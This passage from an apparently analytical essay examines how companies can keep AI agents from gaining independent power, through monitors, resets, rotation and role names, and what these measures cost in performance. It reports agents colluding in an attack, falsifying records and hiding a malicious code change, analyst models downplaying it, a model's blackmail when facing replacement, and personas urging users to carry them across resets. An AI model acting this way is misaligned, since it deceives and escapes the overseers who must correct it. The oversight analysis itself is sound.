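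METR's investigation was, in effect, another test of whether a model will report its own kind, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model identified the agents that had joined the attack, the falsified records and many of the deceptive acts that METR describes. In July, by contrast, no agent on the board reported anything to a human. The AI analysts had clear instructions to look for misconduct, and people were waiting to read their findings.

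The analysts were also too charitable. One reported that an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst said the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they were.

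These results come from very different situations, none of which involved a monitor working alongside other agents for months. But they suggest that a model is much more likely to report misconduct when reporting it is its job, and that people shouldn't rely on the model's judgment of how serious the misconduct is.

### Giving a counterweight a reason to resist

Given these findings, the company could use a model from a different developer as its fourth instance and have it read a copy of the logs that the other three can't edit. The instance would have an explicit duty to report misuse and a direct way to reach an engineer, which would address the two main reasons the July agents gave for staying silent. It would not share notes with the others or be told whether they had been helpful in the past.

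The monitor also needs some power to intervene, because an engineer may be asleep when it raises an alarm. Letting it freeze keys is safer than letting it use them, but still dangerous, because a monitor that froze every key could take the website down, and the staff might then hesitate to overrule it. In Sudan, the force that was supposed to protect the ruler grew strong enough to help remove him. The company could limit the risk by making each freeze expire after an hour unless a person confirms it, though an attacker could then try to wait it out.

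Adding a second monitor would help only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of misconduct. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of misconduct will get past both. If they are copies of one model and fail on almost all the same cases, nearly 20% will. Models from different developers should do better than copies, but they may still miss some of the same cases. The company can test a pair by planting harmless examples of misconduct in the logs and counting how many both monitors miss.

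## Relationships that outlast an AI agent

Isolation and monitoring act on the agents themselves, but part of an agent's power can come from its relationships with people. Relationships are the hardest kind of power to reset, because a company can wipe an agent's notes and cancel its keys but can't erase what customers, staff and suppliers think of the agent. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a popular model and brought it back within days because so many users objected.

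### Affection, dependence and reputation

Suppose an agent that runs a company's cloud accounts also answers employees' questions. After six months, some employees have grown fond of it and would complain if it were replaced. The company also depends on it, because only the agent's notes explain why the servers are laid out as they are. It has a reputation with the cloud provider's sales staff, who have learned that its emails are accurate and no longer call anyone to check.

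The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Affection can come from a friendly manner that the developer trained into the model, dependence from engineers moving to other work, and reputation from months of correct invoices. Intention matters more once these relationships exist, because an agent trying to stay in its post could ask the employees to defend it, or ask the provider for credit in the company's name. People may also defend an agent without being asked.

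Moving an official to a distant province tends to break up their patronage network, even though the network consists of other people. People attached to an AI model, by contrast, can reach it from any account as long as someone still runs it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for most users. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one goal of GPT-5 was to spare people from choosing between models.

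Users protested immediately, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it back, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

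Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some of the anger was about having no choice. Of the 31 posts that called the change forced or imposed, 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. With so few posts in the first group and only 381 accounts in the whole sample, the study is a poor guide to users in general.

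On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so the share was higher among people who could choose it.

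The second withdrawal provoked even more protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. This time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice, offered replacements closer to what users wanted, and waited until few people still used the model. Since September, ChatGPT had also been switching some emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had picked, which may have made GPT-4o less attractive. We can't tell which of these mattered most.

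### Was this independent power?

Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe in 1985 after customers protested against a new one, and people didn't take this as evidence that the drink had power. On this view, paying customers held the power in August 2025, and GPT-4o was merely the product they wanted to buy.

But GPT-4o, unlike a soft drink, talked with its supporters every day and could have asked them to protest. Lai's and Wu's studies weren't designed to show whether it did, but an agent can have independent power without ever using it.

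OpenAI also had a safety reason for preferring GPT-5. It had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Users' affection therefore kept in service a model that OpenAI considered worse in this respect. OpenAI could switch the model off in an afternoon, but it wasn't willing to accept the consequences, so it couldn't readily take the power back.

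This seems to count as independent power, though narrow and temporary. It affected one decision and was gone six months later. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's more general concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If companies keep the models that people fight for, models that inspire attachment will last longer, even if no model seeks it.

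### Personas that users carry

Users can also carry part of an agent across a reset by saving text and pasting it into a new session or a different model. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes ChatGPT users who believed they had awakened a conscious persona. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others kept "spores", files that described one persona in enough detail to restore it later. Users often moved their personas to other companies' models, and Lopez thinks the AI often suggested the move.

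OpenAI can delete its own records of a conversation, but it cannot delete a file on a user's laptop or stop the user from pasting that file into a competitor's product.

Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and tried a few seeds, about half of which worked even on GPT-5. This is decent evidence that the practice exists, but weak evidence about how common it is or what causes it. Lopez looked for striking cases, had few full transcripts, and often had to infer which model was involved and whether a person or an AI had written a post.

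Lopez calls many of these personas parasitic because they feed users' false beliefs and get users to spread them, but thinks this was probably not deliberately planned. One reader objected that people who believe they are helping a conscious being have an ordinary, if misguided, reason to spread its messages. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person takes part willingly. This dispute matters less to an operator than the copying, which defeats a reset whatever the user's motive.

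Later research supports the claim about copying. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analyzed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many participants copied their companion's memory logs and instructions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another model. Many said that their companion had encouraged the move, and one described theirs as "afraid of disappearing". These are users' own accounts, from communities devoted to AI companions, so we can't infer from them how often a model would suggest moving unprompted.

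The copies are often imperfect. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on human-like AI companions took effect, and several providers restricted or withdrew characters that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on the social network RedNote and found that saved conversations didn't always bring back the familiar relationship. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) expected that a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. Text can carry over facts and habits of speech, but some of what people valued was apparently in the old model's weights.

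AI agents can pass ideas across resets without any human help. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a prompt that promoted a cause, such as protecting whales, and told it to spread the idea. They had improved these prompts over many rounds, keeping the ones that spread best. Agents that took up the cause wrote it into their memory files, where it could survive the loss of their context. The most successful prompts often drifted toward themes of consciousness and persistence, much like the personas Lopez described. Harmful causes spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. Nobody has shown that a warning would work as well on users who are fond of a persona.

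### When an organization can't do without an agent

Some research suggests that people lose skills when AI does part of their work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics introduced an AI system that detects growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The review reports no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in this way.

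*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much they had kept reasoning for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters said they feared they couldn't do parts of their job without AI.

These studies concern dependence on AI in general, so the Pentagon's attempt to stop using a particular AI, Anthropic's Claude, is more relevant. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use, a defense official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competitors were "just behind" on specialized government work. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a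 supply-chain risk and ordered a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users were slow to stop using Claude and others prepared to go back to it, expecting the dispute to end.

Users in the department estimated that fully replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. Most of that time would be spent retraining tools, rebuilding connections to other software and checking that everything still worked. People who prefer Claude have a reason to exaggerate, but even a nine-month replacement would have missed the deadline.

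Claude didn't have to seek any of this, and the bargaining power went mainly to Anthropic. The obstacles also seem to have been connections and approvals, which an organization can list and work through, rather than information found only in Claude's notes. Researchers don't seem to have studied the harder case, in which a company can't understand its own systems without one agent's notes.

### Anthropic's commitments on retiring models

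In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* set out four drawbacks of retiring a model:

- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when facing replacement, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail scenario.
- Researchers lose the chance to study the old model.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, which Anthropic considers the most speculative concern.

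Anthropic can't afford to keep every model running, because the cost grows with the number of models. It promised instead to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its retirement and record its preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about retiring but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users.

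Preserving the weights makes retirement reversible, which could plausibly reassure users and give a model less reason to resist. But the announcement doesn't include a test of whether the promise changes how models behave when they face replacement.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model, partly because many people are fond of it. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was interested in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review and post the essays, and intend to veto them only rarely.

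If models have interests, this is an easy way to respect them. It is an awkward precedent for anyone worried about independent power, though, because a well-loved model stayed available and gained a public audience. The immediate risk is small, since Anthropic can stop posting the essays at any time. But GPT-4o's return suggests that stopping would be harder if the newsletter had devoted readers.

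### Role names, handovers and human work

The company could have its agent sign emails as "Cloud Accounts" instead of "Maya", so that suppliers deal with a role. This should help the company keep the agent's reputation, because it owns the address and can give it to a successor. But suppliers would then trust the successor from its first day, so they should still confirm large commitments with a person.

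A role name would probably do less to reduce users' affection for an agent. ChatGPT kept its name in August 2025 and old conversations continued with GPT-5, yet users noticed the change at once. Avoiding creating the attachment might work better. China's new rules prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence, but it is too early to know whether this will make AI systems easier to retire. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether agents with role names are easier to replace than agents with personal names.

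Written handovers are a remedy for dependence on an agent. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing a new model on the old one's stored memory and keeping the original records, because information can be lost when the old model writes it down, when the software retrieves it or when the new model reads it. It is hard to tell what a handover leaves out just by reading it, so the company could give it to an engineer and ask them to do a real task, such as moving a database, without the old agent's help. This would test whether the handover contains the necessary facts, but it wouldn't change how anyone feels about the old agent.

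The company could also switch the agent off on a schedule, such as one week each quarter, and have people do the work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyzes a similar choice, in which an employer decides how far to keep workers involved even though the AI already performs better. Giving people feedback on how they use the agent is less drastic and may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who got such feedback handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant.

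The kind of work humans do matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Engineers who spent their week restarting servers from a checklist might therefore get little practice in the skills they are most likely to lose.

None of these sources tests whether a week of human work each quarter would keep a company able to replace its agent. The company could find out by staging an unfamiliar fault in each of those weeks, timing the repair, and checking whether the engineers get slower over the year.

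## The cost in AI performance

Wiping an AI agent's memory usually makes it worse at long-running work, but a badly kept memory can be worse than none. Splitting the work among several agents can nearly double performance on one kind of task and cut it by more than two thirds on another. Replacing an agent can leave performance almost unchanged, but mainly when the successor inherits everything, and such a replacement does little to limit power.

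### Working past the context limit

An agent's context is limited, so during long tasks the harness has to summarize earlier work, save notes or start afresh, even if nobody is worried about power. Filling the context to its limit doesn't work well either. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows. The decline is gradual and affects all models to some degree.

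Compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, and the same agent continues from there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops repetitive tool output, and reloads the five files it used most recently. The agent loses little performance if the summary is good. But the summary can omit a detail that looks unimportant at the time and matters much later.

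An agent can also rely on saved notes. One agent playing Pokémon kept counts over thousands of steps, mapped the places it had explored, and recorded which attacks worked on which opponents. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued hours-long training sequences in the game.

After a reset, the new instance works from a handover. In a harness Anthropic described in November 2025, the handover included a list of features showing which had passed their tests, a progress file, a start-up script, and a Git repository, which stores the code's history (summarized in AI Engineer, 2026).

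Some models worked better with resets. In a March 2026 account of building software with long-running agents, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic had to start a fresh instance to stop this, because summarizing the history wasn't enough. The resets made the system slower and more complicated, and they used more tokens, the pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for.

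Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost this habit, so Anthropic removed the resets. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* says they had become "dead weight". Resetting some agents used to improve their performance. With newer models, a company that resets an agent to limit its power is more likely to lose some performance.

### What agents lose without memory

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on MetaClaw, which has 346 rounds of tasks over 30 simulated workdays. Each model worked with no memory, with the memory built into its harness, and with memory systems from other suppliers. The table shows how often five of the models passed when Claude Code was the harness.

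| Model | No memory | Built-in memory | Best added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5% | 50.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 49.7% | 69.7% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.0% | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Every model did worse without memory in both harnesses where the team tested this. In Claude Code, the ten models passed an average of 61% of the time with built-in memory and 48% without it, so removing memory eliminated about a fifth of their successes. MetaClaw follows an agent through a continuous month of work, so the loss would probably be smaller on largely unrelated tasks.

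Adding a separate memory system didn't reliably help. In another harness called Hermes, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.5% of the time with built-in memory, but 65.0% with one added system and 66.8% with the other.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured the value of experience more directly. They ran each system through a series of related problems, then gave it the same problems with a fresh start every time. Their "normalized gain" is

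(score with experience − score with fresh starts) / (maximum score − score with fresh starts)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 with fresh starts and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points.

In one task, agents answered 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews. The table names were obscure, and some prices were in cents and others in dollars. An agent that worked out these quirks early could answer later questions with fewer queries.

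The 12 systems' average gains from experience ranged from 6.2% to 25.4%, so starting afresh every time would have made each one perform worse overall. But even the best system missed most of the possible improvement, and it learned very little from experience at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase, or studying groups of patients. An agent loses little in a reset if it wasn't learning much, though models released since then may learn more.

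Keeping the whole conversation in context worked better than most of the more elaborate methods. With GPT-5.4, it gave a gain of 20.1% and cost about $18 per run. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gave the same model a gain of 8.6% and cost about $63.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Ding and colleagues collect several results in which a simple baseline beats a memory system. They explain that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. In one test they cite, the environment kept changing, and agents scored well under 40% at keeping their memories up to date. Similarly, agents tested by Asawa and colleagues often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

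Memory can lower an agent's performance even when everything in it comes from correct answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn their experiences into general lessons and keep rewriting them. They tested GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, though not on every attempt. Its success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass of writing lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, and to 38.5% after ten passes.

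Newer models had similar trouble when they managed their own memories. The table shows their accuracy on a longer series of puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |

By the end, wiping the memory would have helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and hurt Claude Sonnet 5. Restoring a version of the memory from around the peak would probably have helped all four.

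Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to the repeated rewriting of lessons. The models merged lessons from puzzles that had little in common and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had always solved, its accuracy fell to 52.6% after ten rounds of updating the lessons one puzzle at a time, but stayed at 100% when it wrote its lessons from all the records together. Agents that kept only the original records did about as well as those with lessons, and sometimes better.

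This suggests a kind of reset that might reduce performance very little. The company could delete its agent's lessons every month but keep the original records, then have a new instance rewrite the lessons from all the records.

Dividing an agent's memory by task can also help performance. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that sorts tasks into groups and gives each group its own memory. The paper reports that, on 398 mixed tasks and across four models, this system scored higher than one shared history and cost 65–72% less. Separating memory this way would also limit what any one instance could learn about the rest of the company's work, so here a measure that restricts power may improve performance.

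### Safety instructions lost in summaries

A summary can drop a limit on what the agent may do, as in the payroll example. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that routine summarizing can remove even an instruction to "confirm before acting", without any attacker. They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, ignored explicit instructions and resisted shutdown.

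Keeping the full history doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues also cite Hadeliya and colleagues, who found that models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. An instruction that is still in the context may have less effect than it did at the start.

A reset can therefore make an agent safer, because the new instance gets the company's instructions in full. This works only if the instructions come from the company's own file and not from the previous instance's handover, which may have the same omissions as a summary. The harness could add that file to every new context and after every summary, which would use only a few extra tokens. For the most important rules, permissions are more reliable, because an agent with no access to payroll can't change it, whatever its summary leaves out.

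### What splitting the work costs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

The teams were organized in four ways. In independent teams, agents worked without communicating, and the system joined their answers. In centralized teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, agents discussed the work with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on each set of tasks.

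| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can read news about regulation while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have done both almost instantly.

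On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied so much that the average is little help in deciding whether to split a particular job. The computing budget was also fixed. Centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and hybrid teams about six times as many, so each agent had less computing left for its own work. A company willing to pay for more computing might lose less performance.

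Teams did best on tasks that single agents found hard. The study's most statistically robust finding was that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The models tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's, but if the threshold still holds, splitting work among agents should become less attractive as models improve.

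Isolating agents from one another, which should make collusion hardest, had the worst overall results. Teams of isolated agents completed 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for a single agent and 45–48% for the other teams. Because isolated agents could not communicate, they could not catch one another's mistakes before those mistakes reached the final answer.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused during a task, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

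The independent agents all worked toward a single answer, whereas the company would give its agents separate jobs. If the bills, user accounts and servers rarely affect one another, isolating the agents that manage them might barely reduce performance. It would reduce performance more when a job involves all three, such as moving a large database to new servers and giving staff access to it while staying within budget.

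A central coordinator would restore much of the lost performance, but it would also learn how the agents' work fits together, which would give it some of the advantages of a general. The company could limit this risk by letting it assign work without giving it any access credentials.

Using different models can make collusion harder, but it may also reduce performance. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralized ones averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, while the decentralized ones scored about 2 points higher. These agents were working together on a task, so the results are limited evidence about using a different model only as a monitor.

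*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from adding agents level off or fall as teams grow, because agents repeat one another's work and spend more effort on coordination.

In a March 2026 account, Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent with a team of three (a planner, a builder and a tester). Both had to make a program for designing video games. The team cost more than 20 times as much, but its games worked, while characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This was one comparison by one engineer, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

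The builder had to divide the job into stages with the earlier model, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it worked for more than two hours without doing so. The tester was no longer needed on tasks the model could do reliably alone, though on harder projects the tester still found serious gaps.

The tester is somewhat like a counterweight, because its job is to object to another agent's work. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate tester skeptical than to make the builder critical of itself. But early versions of the tester found real faults, then decided they weren't important and approved the work. A tester may both improve an agent's work and give the company a check on the agent, but one that looks for bugs won't necessarily notice a stolen key.

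### Shorter terms or less carry-over

Rotation takes up working time at every handover. A company can limit power by shortening each agent's term or by passing less to the next agent. The example below compares the two using invented numbers.

The peak follows from the earlier formula for carry-over. If an agent gains g units of power a day, serves for T days and passes on a share k, the peak settles at

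gT / (1 − k)

With g = 1, T = 10 and k = 0.9, the peak is 100. Suppose also that each handover normally takes half a day, but takes a full day when carry-over falls to 50%, because the successor must find out more for itself.

| Policy | Peak power | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day terms, 90% carry-over | 100 | 5% |
| Five-day terms, 90% carry-over | 50 | 10% |
| Ten-day terms, 50% carry-over | 20 | 10% |

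Halving the term uses up as much working time as reducing carry-over but leaves the agent with much more power. To limit the agent's power to a peak of 20 by shortening terms alone, the company would need two-day terms and would lose a quarter of the agent's working time.

A short trial could hide how much shorter terms limit power. With 90% carry-over, power after one month reaches 27 with ten-day terms and 23 with five-day terms. After six months, it reaches 85 with ten-day terms and 49 with five-day terms.

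The best choice depends on how much working time each handover takes up when less is carried over. If it took up three days, the ten-day term would lose 30% of its working time, and two-day terms with 90% carry-over would be better. The formula also treats power as a single quantity and assumes that every agent gains it at the same rate, though a successor with good notes might gain it faster than its predecessor did. Counting lost hours misses the mistakes that a successor with poor notes might keep making for days after the handover.

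### Notes that preserve both knowledge and power

The notes that help a new agent do its job can also help it use power it shouldn't have. Suppose the cloud agent's notes contain these lines:

- The server with no name produces the quarterly tax reports, so don't shut it down.
- The key for copying files between accounts is in the old backup folder.
- For urgent spending, ask the deputy finance director, who approves requests without questions.

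The new agent needs the line about the tax server, but not the line about the key if the company gives it proper access. The last line is harder to classify, because it would help an honest agent keep the website running and a dishonest one spend money without scrutiny.

Credentials are the easiest kind of power to keep out of the notes one instance leaves for the next. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a vault holds the passwords and tokens for outside services. When the agent asks to use one of these services, a separate program fetches the credential and makes the request. The credential never reaches the agent or its harness, so no instance can write it down. If the keys also expire, a company can pass on more knowledge without passing on as much access.

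The same service makes replacement very easy. It stores a complete log of events outside the harness, so if the harness fails, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. If a company used this method for rotation, nearly everything the old agent knew would pass to the new one. There would be almost no loss of performance, but the rotation would do very little to limit power that depends on knowledge.

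AI products seem to be moving toward letting agents carry more over between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and organizes its memories for later use. Developers want this because it should make agents better at their work. A company worried about agents gaining independent power would have to check what the process keeps.

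Keeping original records has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues found them more reliable than lessons that a model keeps rewriting, but they are also more likely to contain the location of a forgotten key or the name of a lenient manager. A compromise would be to store the records where only a separate instance can read them. That instance could write new notes for each successor, and an engineer could remove anything the successor doesn't need. The review would take staff time, and the engineer might still miss a line whose importance isn't obvious.

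### How the costs compare with those of armies

Replacing an AI agent should reduce performance less than replacing a general, because companies can copy much of what the agent knows. A general needs months to get to know new troops, whereas a new instance of the same model starts with its predecessor's underlying skills and can read the predecessor's notes in minutes.

Some knowledge is still hard to pass on. An agent may learn from hundreds of small incidents that a server is unreliable but never write this down. If the agent's context is lost, its successor has to learn this again, as a new commander does.

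Copying also doesn't eliminate the work of coordination. The Minecraft teams, like Iraq's divided forces, did badly at work that required close cooperation. Three copies of a model may have identical skills, but each has access only to its own context. They have to exchange messages about what they have done, which takes time, and a message can leave out something important.

Companies can at least measure the loss in performance in advance, which a ruler can't do without fighting a war. In a test environment, a company could give copies of last month's tasks to the old agent, a successor with full notes and a successor with edited notes. Comparing their mistakes and completion times would show how much performance the company would lose by passing on less information.
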